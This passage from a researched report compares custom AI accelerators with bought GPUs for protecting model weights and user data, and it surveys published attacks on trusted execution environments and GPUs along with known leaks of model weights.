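| Apple, Private Cloud Compute on Nvidia GPUs | The same | User data | Documented feature, phased in from June 2026 | Programs and live servers promised to researchers |
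| Amazon, Nitro with Trainium | No access for AWS staff | Weights, user data and training data | Documented feature | NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023, before Trainium2 |
| Amazon, Trainium2 | Encrypted flow to the accelerator | Weights, user data and training data | Stated aim | Nothing to check yet |
| Microsoft, Maia 100 | Encrypted links between chips | Whatever crosses the links | Documented feature | Not known |
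| Meta, Private Processing on bought chips | No access for Meta | User data | Documented feature | Trail of Bits, 28 findings; NCC Group |
| Anthropic, rented chips | Weights encrypted until a protected loader opens them | Mainly weights | Stated aim | Early research |

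## Does designing the chip yourself protect more than buying one?

Any company can already buy accelerators with confidential computing from Nvidia. Beyond that, designing a custom chip gives a developer control over the chip's features, firmware and signing keys, which mainly helps it protect its own weights. Users may be worse off, because they can end up relying on one company for everything.

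### Five features that take years to get

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 lists five features for accelerators that hold a developer's most sensitive models. Together, these features should keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables or attacks the chip physically.

| Feature | What Thiergart and colleagues ask for | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
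| Root of trust | A built-in identity key, key storage that the host can't reach, and attestation | Offers attestation |
| Device-controlled memory isolation | The accelerator alone decides when to block the host, and no administrator can override it | Depends on a TEE in the CPU |
| Link encryption | Hardware encrypts all data that passes between accelerators | Encrypts NVLink |
| Tamper protection | The accelerator detects attacks on its cores and memory, and may wipe its data in response | Commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models |
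| Execution integrity | The accelerator runs only signed code, down to the single operations that make up a model's work | Depends on a TEE in the CPU |

Execution integrity is hard to achieve because even signed operations can do harm if they run in the wrong order. Suppose a developer has to approve one operation that copies data within the accelerator's memory and another that sends finished results to the host. An attacker who controls the host could use the first to copy weights into the area for results and the second to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products lack a defence against it.

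They suggest two defences. Firmware can check the whole sequence of tasks, as in the Ascend-CC prototype. Or programmers can fuse many operations into one large program, or kernel, and verify that it leaks nothing, which leaves the host little to rearrange. Jalapeño already works somewhat like this. According to TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, its kernel contains the entire inference loop and needs little help from the CPU. OpenAI presumably did this for speed, and the description doesn't show that the chip checks signatures. But the design suggests that a security measure that is awkward on a general-purpose GPU might add little overhead on a single-purpose chip.

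Most of the five features have to be in the design before tape-out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell AI companies to approach chip vendors while the architecture can still change, since "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively". Their task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Jalapeño will have taken a little over three years to go from first hiring to volume production. At that pace, a chip begun in March 2026, when the draft appeared, would reach volume production in the second half of 2029. Jalapeño taped out four months before the draft, so OpenAI's best opportunity to add the features is probably its third-generation chip, which is still being planned.

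### What an owner controls

A vendor with thousands of customers builds the features most of them will pay for, and few need protection against someone physically probing the chip. A company that designs its own chip can choose to include that protection.

A company that designs its own chip can also leave out functions it does not need. A GPU on general sale has to support graphics software, scientific computing and cloud customers who share a chip, and each function adds circuits and firmware that could contain a flaw. A chip that only runs one company's language models needs much less of both. Debugging circuits are harder to leave out, because engineers rely on them to find faults in a new design, and a first-generation chip has the most faults to find.

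Control of the firmware may matter more than either. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, because firmware runs all the other protections. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore switch those protections off. The vendor holds that key for a bought accelerator, while a company that designs its own chip can hold the key itself and repair flaws without waiting for a vendor's next release. The company must then also guard the key against its own staff, for example by splitting it so that no employee can sign firmware alone.

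A large buyer can get some of this control without designing a chip. The draft standard, written largely for buyers, calls for them to put the security features into purchase contracts and test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

A customer can have a lot of influence over the design of a supplier's chip. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* reports that Anthropic was "heavily involved in the design process" of Amazon's Trainium2, so much so that the chip was almost becoming a custom Anthropic programme. The benefit it describes is memory bandwidth per dollar, which suited Anthropic's training plans. An encrypted path all the way into Trainium2 is still only a stated aim of Amazon's.

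OpenAI had more control than that over Jalapeño, yet its public accounts of the chip describe no security features. A company that designs its own chip doesn't have to persuade a vendor to add security features, but it still has to pay for them.

### Less testing and a new supply chain

Anyone can rent an H100 by the hour and try to break its security, but outside researchers can't do that with Jalapeño because OpenAI keeps it for itself. Jalapeño's flaws are therefore more likely to stay hidden until an attacker or an OpenAI engineer finds them.

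People who didn't design a chip can find flaws in its software. Soon after Anthropic was founded in 2021, Amazon's chip designers gave its researchers a first-generation Trainium to try over a weekend. By the end of that weekend, an Anthropic employee had found a flaw in the compiler, the software that turns AI programs into instructions for the chip, according to Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon's big AI investment*. Semafor doesn't describe it as a security flaw, but compilers matter for security because a signature on a program doesn't protect against a mistake the compiler has already put in it.

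Defenders of custom chips can reply that attackers can't rent a Jalapeño to practise on either. This probably hinders criminals more than it hinders an intelligence service, which might bribe a technician for a board. A better reply is that the owner can hire testers and give them the complete design files, which Nvidia's customers don't receive. Good testers with the full design may find more flaws than a crowd of outsiders without it. The owner would then have to publish enough of the results for others to believe them.

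A custom design also creates secrets that other companies have to hold. Broadcom produced the physical layout for Jalapeño, so it presumably knows where every protective circuit is. The factory that makes the silicon may also write the identity keys into it, and a dishonest employee there could then copy them. It is safer for each chip to generate its own key, so that the factory receives only the public half. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

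Nvidia has the same problem, and TSMC makes its chips too. But Nvidia has managed this supply chain for many generations and can spread the cost of securing it over all its customers. Anthropic has not yet named a manufacturer for its chip.

Customisation can make sabotage easier to detect, but it also makes it easier to target. According to the American government's security catalogue, on which the SL5 draft builds, substitutions are easier to detect when parts are customised. An owner can also compare finished chips with its own design files, for example by X-ray, though this is slow and inspecting fine detail destroys some of the samples. But a saboteur at the factory knows whose models a custom chip will hold, whereas a tampered Nvidia GPU might go to an unrelated buyer, such as a weather service.

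### Trusting one company three times

A hospital might send patient records to an OpenAI model running on Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia makes the accelerator and vouches for it, Microsoft runs the data center, and OpenAI writes the software. If the service uses confidential computing properly, none of the three companies can easily read the records on its own.

Suppose OpenAI runs the same model on its own chips in its own data centre. It makes the hardware, operates it and signs the certificates that prove the hardware is genuine. If it wanted to cheat, it could issue a genuine certificate for a key that it keeps on an ordinary computer. OpenAI could then have that computer report any measurement, and the hospital's checks would all pass. Attestation by a chip's owner protects the hospital from outside intruders and from most OpenAI employees, but not from OpenAI as a company.

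Public code logs, like the one Google keeps for Private AI Compute, solve part of this problem. If the user's device connects only to servers whose programs are listed, an operator that wants to run an altered program has to leave a permanent public record of it. But the log can't expose a server that uses the false certificate to misreport which program it is running.

To prevent that, someone outside the company must also vouch for the hardware. Apple arranges this by requiring two roots of trust from independent makers, and a developer could do the same by pairing its own accelerator with another firm's security chip. The security chip would have to be able to check the accelerator, not just the server around it. Outside auditors could also inspect how the developer issues certificates. None of these measures rules out a hidden function in the accelerator.

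Designing the chip does protect model weights more, because the developer doesn't need protection from itself. When Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs in Google's cloud, Google has designed the accelerator, controls the start-up checks and employs the staff who run the building. Amazon has the same roles with Trainium. With its own chip, Anthropic would take over the first two roles even if it still rented the building. That concentration of trust should worry a hospital, but it gives the developer a good reason to own the design.

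### One model on several makes of chip

Anthropic already uses four makes of accelerator, and its own chip would be a fifth. According to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, the company manages them "as a single, fungible pool", with software that sends each job to the chip that suits it best. This is efficient, but a thief can target any place that holds a complete copy of a model.

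Some invented numbers show how the risk adds up. Suppose that a determined attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each of four platforms in a year, and that the four chances are independent. The chance that at least one gives way is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

If the developer adds a custom chip with only a 1% risk and puts the same model on it, the total rises:

1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.99) ≈ 19.4%.

Adding a custom chip as a fifth platform would leave the total risk at 18.5%, even if the chip were perfectly secure. The custom chip reduces the risk only if the developer takes the model off the other platforms. If the model runs on the custom chip alone, the risk falls to 1%.

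Using products from different suppliers can improve security when an attacker has to get through every layer. Thiergart and colleagues ask for two network encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, on each connection between sites. With a 5% chance of breaking each, an attacker has a 0.25% chance of breaking both. If two makes of accelerator each hold a full copy of the model, the attacker needs to break only one, and the chance of breaking at least one is 9.75%. Using several makes of chip protects a developer against shortages and against a flaw that forces it to shut one make down, but it doesn't keep the weights secret.

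Outsiders can't easily tell which of Anthropic's platforms is the least secure, and the make of chip is only one factor. For Nvidia capacity alone, Tom's Hardware lists four companies that supply Anthropic: SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda. They have different buildings and staff, and the same GPU can run with its protections on or off.

A dispute on the online forum LessWrong concerns the people who run those buildings. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safety commitments, commits it to withstanding corporate espionage teams. Anthropic promised less protection against "insiders", but the post argues that this term can't reasonably include everyone at Amazon or Google with access to machines that process the weights. On this reading, Anthropic would have to withstand a theft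 ordered by executives at its cloud partners.

Someone who wrote of "our RSP" replied that this threat was out of scope, and doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners with their executives' approval. That doubt seems reasonable, since a cloud company caught doing so would lose far more than a model is worth to it. But the argument is about motive, and doesn't address how much a partner's staff could take if they tried, or if somebody else recruited them.

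Anthropic can't quickly concentrate Claude on one well-protected platform. Its commitments to Google and Amazon run to July 2033 and April 2036, and it owes minimum payments on both whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. A cheaper solution would be to keep all the platforms but release the key for its most valuable model only to the ones it trusts most, and run smaller or older models on the rest. Anthropic would then lose some of the flexibility it advertises to investors.

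### Hidden functions and the H20 dispute

A buyer can also worry that the seller, or the seller's government, has built a hidden function into the chip. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 GPU and to submit documents about them. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export limits.

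The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and a bill introduced that May, the Chip Security Act, which would have required a way to verify the chips' location. It also claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not identify any suspicious circuit, firmware routine or network traffic in its notice.

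Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that the chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers and hostile states would eventually exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

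The regulator's notice showed that some American politicians wanted such functions, not that the H20 had them. Nvidia replied with a denial and an argument against backdoors, but no test of the chip. Both sides also had other interests. China was encouraging its companies to buy domestic accelerators, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling there.

A buyer has no practical way to confirm alone that a chip has no secret functions, because it would have to rule them out across billions of transistors. A company that designs its own chip has the full plans and knows what each part is for, which is a real security argument for in-house design. It still depends on the design software, any circuits it licenses from other firms and the factory, but it has to trust fewer outsiders than a buyer does.

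Tracking and remote shutdown threaten a buyer's ability to use a chip more than the secrecy of its data. A cap on outgoing traffic would slow a hidden function that stole weights, but the function could send out a signing key instead. A typical signing key is 32 bytes, which would pass through a cap of one megabyte per second in 32 millionths of a second. With that key, a thief who had already copied the encrypted model could forge an attestation and ask the key service to unlock the model.

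### Weights fixed in the silicon

Some chips do not need to load the weights. Taalas, a Canadian company, builds a trained model's weights permanently into the chip's structure. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that AMD agreed to buy the company in 2026 for up to $2.9 billion, $1.4 billion of it conditional, and had completed the purchase by November. Taalas's first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and produces about 17,000 tokens per second by the company's measurements. It needs no HBM because the weights are already beside the circuits that use them.

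This makes it much harder to copy the weights over a network. The server has no weight file or decryption key, and the weights never pass through the host's memory, so an intruder who controls the host finds no weights to copy. Prompts gain much less protection because they still arrive through the host.

The weights are exposed in other places, starting before the chip is made. Network World reports that Taalas can adapt its design to a new model by changing only two metal layers. The plans for those layers must then contain the model in some form, and Taalas and its manufacturer both need the plans, so the developer would be sharing its weights with both companies.

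When the weights are built into a chip's wiring, nobody can encrypt, change or delete them after delivery. A chip that detects tampering can normally wipe its memory, but it can't wipe its wiring. Discarded chips still contain the model, so the owner has to destroy them. A thief may not need to read the weights, because a stolen chip will run the model for anyone who can power it up, unless its designers have added a lock.

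Reading the weights out looks feasible in principle. Reverse engineers have long recovered fixed memory from older chips by dissolving the package, stripping away the layers and photographing the bits, and firms such as TechInsights sell analyses of modern chips. Modern chips have far smaller features, and a thief would have to work out how each pattern of metal represents a number. But all copies of the chip are identical, so a thief needs to succeed only once and can use one sample to correct errors in reading another. A few misreadings might not matter much, since language models usually still work when engineers round every weight.

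The HC1 is a poor test of how well this protection works. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so a thief can download them for nothing.

A larger model would take longer to steal. If each chip holds 8 billion weights, a model with a trillion weights needs 125 different chips, and a thief would have to obtain and read one of each, though all of them would probably be in the same rack.

The models that developers most want to protect are also poor candidates for these chips. A developer's newest model is worth the most to a thief, but it is the one the developer is most likely to replace soon. Making a chip for a new model takes about two months, and chips already in use can't change. Charlie Dai, an analyst quoted by Network World, thinks the technology suits stable models doing mature, predictable work such as customer service and fraud detection.

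## What have attacks on protected hardware shown?

Since 2024, academic researchers have repeatedly broken the TEEs of both Intel and AMD, in one case with a device that cost about $50. Their published attacks on accelerators are less complete, and most target Nvidia workstation cards, which use a different kind of memory from the chips that run the largest models. But Nvidia's confidential computing depends on the CPU beside the GPU, so an attack on the CPU can be enough to break it.

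### Devices on the memory bus

A server's main memory is on modules that plug into slots. Someone who can open the machine can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to record or redirect whatever passes through. TEEs encrypt main memory, so an interposer should capture only scrambled data.

Intel's first version of this encryption, for PCs, protected at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel simplified it, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*. Their main criticism is that the server version is deterministic:

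encrypted data = AES-XTS(key, address, plain data)

The encryption doesn't use a version number, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn which encrypted value stands for which plain one. The server version also lacks protection against replay, so an attacker can put back old encrypted data and the processor will accept it.

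Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, exploited the second weakness. Their interposer cost less than 50 euros and is made for DDR4 memory, the older of the two types in current servers. It behaves normally while the server starts. When a switch is flipped, it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the TEE that encrypts whole virtual machines.

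BadRAM, an earlier attack from the team behind Battering RAM, broke AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a check for redirected addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM is hard to stop because it behaves normally during that check and redirects addresses only afterwards.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could build a dictionary matching encrypted values to plain ones, which they used to recover an SGX attestation key. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two teams' interposers at $50 to $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that, among Intel products, both attacks were specific to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory.

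A few weeks later, in October 2025, the WireTap researchers overcame that limit with TEE.fail (Chuang et al.), which does the same on DDR5, the newer and faster memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. They tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers.

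On the Intel machine, the researchers recovered the key that certifies its attestation keys, although Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date. Anyone with that key can sign any attestation. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and says that the researchers forged a statement with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. On the AMD machine, they recovered only a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide that memory from a device on the bus.

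TEE.fail, however, requires control of the operating system as well as physical access to the server. The interposer monitors only one of at least 16 memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. An intruder with an hour in the server room would struggle to do this, but a cloud operator, or an administrator who is allowed into the building, already has both kinds of access.

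None of these devices can tap an accelerator's HBM, because HBM has no slot for an interposer. But in Nvidia's design, the unencrypted model and users' prompts also pass through the protected virtual machine on the CPU, whose memory is on ordinary modules.

### Why a stolen CPU key defeats an intact GPU

The attestation key is more valuable to an attacker than anything in one server's memory. An independent analysis, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), stresses that Nvidia's system works only with a TEE on the CPU. Nvidia's verification service therefore checks a report signed by the GPU together with measurements from the Intel or AMD processor (NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*).

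The key service in the earlier example releases a model's key only to an approved program on genuine hardware. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is running with its protections on, but not who is using it. Only the program in the CPU's TEE can establish that, and only the CPU's signature shows that the program is there. A thief with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's signed report on an ordinary computer, but still needs a valid report from a real GPU, which can be in a different machine.

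Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, software from Phala Network for running applications inside Intel's TDX. They presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and passed Nvidia's checks while running the workload without a trusted execution environment. One of the two applications they attacked was a front end for a language model. The GPU worked as designed, and they didn't extract any key from it.

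Asad and Grunseid write that on a protected Blackwell system the weights, prompts and answers are protected "the entire time". This is true only as long as nobody has a signing key from a CPU that the verifier accepts. The demonstration also shows a limit to Apple's rule that two independent companies must vouch for the hardware. Two makers already vouch for the hardware in Nvidia's scheme, and the attack worked because nothing tied their statements to the same machine. Apple's ledger of approved machines would help more than the two-company rule if the user's device checks each signature against a particular listed machine.

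An accelerator that does all its own attestation, like the Ascend-CC prototype, does not rely on a CPU key that an attacker could steal. This is probably the best security argument for building a TEE into a custom chip.

### Attacks that need no screwdriver

Software alone has also broken AMD's TEE. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and write the memory of protected virtual machines. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* traces the flaw to the motherboard's firmware, which has to lock certain memory settings during start-up. Firmware that leaves them unlocked can stop AMD's protection from initializing while the processor reports no problem. The researchers could then switch on debugging after a virtual machine had passed attestation, or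 forge the attestation. Their attack worked every time on a Zen 5 server.

AMD responded differently to this flaw than to the interposers. It gave the flaw an official vulnerability number and released firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD had little choice, because its own threat model treats the motherboard firmware as untrusted.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a worse attack on the older EPYC Milan processors. Researchers combined two flaws to run their own code on the chip's security processor and extract the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD's chips derive a different key for each firmware version, which lets a customer insist on the latest. But someone with the seed can derive the key for the latest version while running an old one. An update can prevent the seed from being extracted, but it can't replace a seed that has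 already leaked.

These results matter for custom accelerators because several of them rely on AMD processors. Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD's TEE for its CPU servers, and the planned TPU 8tx system has an AMD host. A developer that designs its own accelerator can therefore still be exposed to a flaw in the host processor. For Google's own service, the practical risk from Fabricked looks small because the attacker would more or less have to be Google, which controls the motherboard firmware and uses its Titan chip to check that firmware.

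### Programs that share a GPU

Cloud companies often let several customers use one GPU, in turn or at the same time. One customer could then attack another without access to the host or physical tampering with the hardware.

An early example, LeftoverLocals (2024), was a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small working area near the cores. An attacker could use this data to reconstruct a language model's answers. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, and the makers issued patches for some of them. It threatened the secrecy of conversations more than that of model weights. *CloakLM* (2026), which cites LeftoverLocals, proposes disguising a model's layout in GPU memory, so that the model is harder to reassemble for a program that can read the memory.

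Most later work uses Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips. These chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program activates one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or the reverse. This lets an attacker change data they don't have permission to access.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia GPU. The researchers found eight bit flips across the four memory banks they tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found none on an A100, a data-centre chip with HBM, or on a laptop RTX 3080. Flipping certain bits can make a small weight enormous, and the researchers used the flips to ruin the accuracy of models. The attack threatened only correctness, since it didn't let them read any data.

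In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same weakness to read secret data. They flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what part of memory each program may use, and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. On an A6000, they read other programs' cryptographic keys and language model weights. They could also sabotage a model by changing a single branch in one of Nvidia's software libraries, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. They also used flaws in Nvidia's driver to take over the host computer.

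The attack requires error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores a few extra bits with each piece of data so that the memory can repair small errors. Nvidia had recommended it as the main defence, but it slows these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out cards with ECC off by default. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

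ECC was not enough either. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer memory far more intensely, producing about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Nvidia's ECC can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but three can go unnoticed. With ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that silently corrupted data.

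They needed only that one to take control of the host. The attack took under two minutes, after four days of preparation. Some detected errors were also usable, because the card kept running for up to 10 milliseconds before shutting down. An attacker who only wants to crash an A6000 can do so about once an hour.

Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia in April 2026, and Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Amir (2026) points out in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that Nvidia had by then been recommending ECC for a year.

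For the weights of the largest models, the most important result in *GPUThor* is that the attack produced no flips on any of the GPUs with HBM that the researchers tried. This is only partly reassuring. Nvidia says in its own notice that Rowhammer may affect several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. The number of flips per gigabyte on the A6000 also rose about 7,000-fold in the year or so between GPUHammer and GPUThor, once researchers understood the memory better. *GPUBreach* marks as "Unknown" whether these attacks work with Nvidia's confidential computing switched on.

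*PAGE404* (2026), a newer study, demonstrated an attack on a data-centre chip, the GH200, which joins an Nvidia CPU and GPU. Customers were using separate partitions of the GPU that are supposed to be isolated. By timing how data moved between the CPU's memory and the GPU's, one customer could tell what kind of work another was doing with about 90% accuracy, and could estimate how many tokens a language model had processed to within about five. The attack reveals some details of a conversation, such as its length, but not the text or the model's weights. The researchers reported it to Nvidia.

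They also built a covert channel, in which a program already inside the victim's partition smuggles data out to an accomplice. It carries 8,100 bits per second, with about 4% of them wrong. A one-terabyte model would take

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8,100 bits per second ≈ 990 million seconds, or about 31 years.

A thief with a copy of the encrypted model needs only the 32-byte key, which would take a thirtieth of a second to extract, plus some repetition to correct errors.

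*GPUBreach* cites recent research in which Nvidia's protected mode also leaked information through the records that the CPU and GPU use to exchange messages, even though the messages were encrypted.

### Electromagnetic emissions

Every chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals, which vary with the calculation it is doing. Someone with a probe close to the chip can record them without connecting anything to it.

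In TPUXtract, researchers at North Carolina State University attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator that runs modest models in devices such as cameras, rather than a data-centre TPU. They recovered the structure of the models on it, meaning the type and size of each layer and how the layers were connected, but not the weights. A rival who knows the structure saves some design work but still has to pay for the training.

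The result also doesn't transfer easily to the TPUs that run Gemini. An Edge TPU can sit on a laboratory bench and run one small model over and over. A data-centre TPU is in a rack beside many others, holds only part of the model, and may be working on many users' requests at once. These conditions add noise and make access harder, but an attack might still succeed.

*Kraken* (2026) tries to recover the weights themselves from an Nvidia GPU's electromagnetic emissions. It models how the emissions of the GPU's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication, depend on the weights they are using. The paper also examines emissions from language models at a greater distance, but describes that part as exploratory. An attacker would have to recover billions of weights for a complete copy, so for now electromagnetic emissions are a much less practical way to steal a model than through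 the host's memory.

### Researchers attack what they can get

All the data-centre hardware in these experiments came from Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Those are the products that a university can buy, often secondhand. Anyone can rent a custom accelerator, such as a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium, and run programs on it, but the cloud company won't let a customer open the case and attach a probe.

Limited access hinders research even on ordinary GPUs. The *GPUThor* researchers owned their A6000 but rented the other three cards, and the cloud company didn't let them switch on ECC, the defence that Nvidia recommends. They therefore never attacked the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four, with ECC on, and could only estimate how often it would crash.

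The absence of published attacks on a custom chip is weak evidence that it is secure, because outsiders can do little to test it. The same absence would be stronger evidence for the H100.

### Is it fair to leave out physical attacks?

Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope. Both companies had stated this exclusion before the attacks.

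There is a reasonable case for leaving physical attacks out of scope. No chip can withstand unlimited time in a well-equipped laboratory, so a maker has to choose which attacks to defend against. Stronger memory encryption also reduces performance. The SGX-style scheme described earlier slowed a simulated accelerator by 22%, and most customers would not accept that to stop an intruder whom their guards should stop anyway. Existing machines can't be fixed in any case, since Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption with an update.

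Chuang and colleagues object that many customers buy confidential computing precisely because they don't want to trust the operator of the building. Keysight likewise notes that the technology was presented as protecting data even from the underlying infrastructure, although its threat models always excluded physical attacks. Excluding those attacks is easier to accept when they require $170,000 and a specialist laboratory than when a hobbyist can carry them out for $1,000.

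How much the exclusion matters depends on where the machine is:

- **The developer's own guarded site.** Here the exclusion is mostly reasonable. The company that wants the secret kept also hires the guards, and can search staff, seal racks and watch who opens them. Against a state that can bribe one of those guards it is less convincing, which is why the SL5 draft asks for tamper protection in the accelerator.
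- **A rented site.** The customer has to rely on the cloud company for physical security. TEEs still stop an administrator who has only software access, and that is worth having. They don't justify a claim that the cloud company could not read the data if it tried.
- **A foreign site or an unknown operator.** Here the exclusion removes most of the protection. A government can order its way into a data centre on its territory. In the blockchain networks that TEE.fail targeted, anyone can join with a machine at home, so the person with physical access may well be the attacker.

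Even at the best site, guards can't stop every attack, because someone can buy a server elsewhere, extract its attestation key, and use that key to impersonate a protected machine to a remote key service. The service can prevent this only by limiting access to specific machines known to be in a safe place, rather than accepting any machine with a valid Intel or AMD signature. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved machines, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting one or adding location checks. This should be easier for a large AI developer than for a blockchain project, because the developer knows where its accelerators are.

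The table lists the attacks by the access they need. The costs exclude the servers and GPUs themselves.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Hardware tested | Result | Fix or maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Memory modules | $10 | AMD TEE | Broke memory protection | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Memory slots | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Corrupted and replayed encrypted memory | Intel: out of scope |
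| WireTap (2025) | Memory slots | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Memory slots and the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD TEEs with DDR5 | Intel attestation key, AMD program's signing key, passed Nvidia's attestation without a TEE | Intel and AMD: out of scope; customers can list trusted machines |
| Fabricked (2026) | Host firmware | None | AMD Zen 5 | Read protected memory, forged attestation | AMD firmware updates |
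| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | Host software | None | AMD EPYC Milan | Seed of the attestation keys | Leaked seeds can't be replaced |
| LeftoverLocals (2024) | Program on the same GPU | None | AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs | Language model's answers | Patches for some devices |
| GPUHammer (2025) | Program on the same GPU | None | Nvidia A6000 | Damaged models; no secrets read | Nvidia: switch on ECC |
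| GPUBreach (2026) | Program on the same GPU | None | Nvidia A6000, ECC off | Keys, weights, control of the host | Nvidia: may update its notice |
| GPUThor (2026) | Program on the GPU | None | Nvidia A6000, ECC on | Crashes, control of the host | Nvidia planned a notice; researchers suggest stronger ECC |
| PAGE404 (2026) | Neighbouring GPU partition | None | Nvidia GH200 | Type of work, number of tokens | Reported to Nvidia |
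| TPUXtract | Probe near the chip | Laboratory equipment | Google Edge TPU | Structure of models, no weights | No fix known |
| Kraken (2026) | Probe near the chip; some tests from further away | Laboratory equipment | Nvidia GPU | Method for extracting weights; exploratory on language models | No fix known |

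## How are models and data actually stolen, and how much could hardware prevent?

In the best-known thefts from AI companies, recipients passed on files that a developer had sent them, an engineer uploaded documents from work, and intruders used stolen passwords. None of these thefts required a probe or an interposer. Confidential computing could have hindered some of them but was irrelevant to most.

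### Leaks by people with permission

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted them on the online forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. The leak didn't require a break-in, because Meta was already giving the files to researchers.

The French developer Mistral lost a model in a similar way in January 2024, when a copy appeared online under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was one of the company's older models and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had rounded its weights to save space, but it still worked well.

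Hardware could have helped prevent only one of these leaks, Mistral's. Meta's researchers wanted to study and modify LLaMA, so they needed weights they could read. Mistral's customer presumably only needed to run the model. Mistral could have sent it an encrypted file and released the key only to an approved program on confidential hardware, the situation OPAQUE's proposed standard is meant for. The customer would still have had physical access to the machine, but an employee who leaks a model out of enthusiasm is unlikely to physically tamper with the hardware.

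A developer can also prevent such leaks by sending the weights to fewer people. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft, and that other companies could use its most capable models only over the internet (VentureBeat). Restricting access this way needs no special hardware, but it rules out customers who insist on running a model on their own machines.

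### The engineer who took Google's chip secrets

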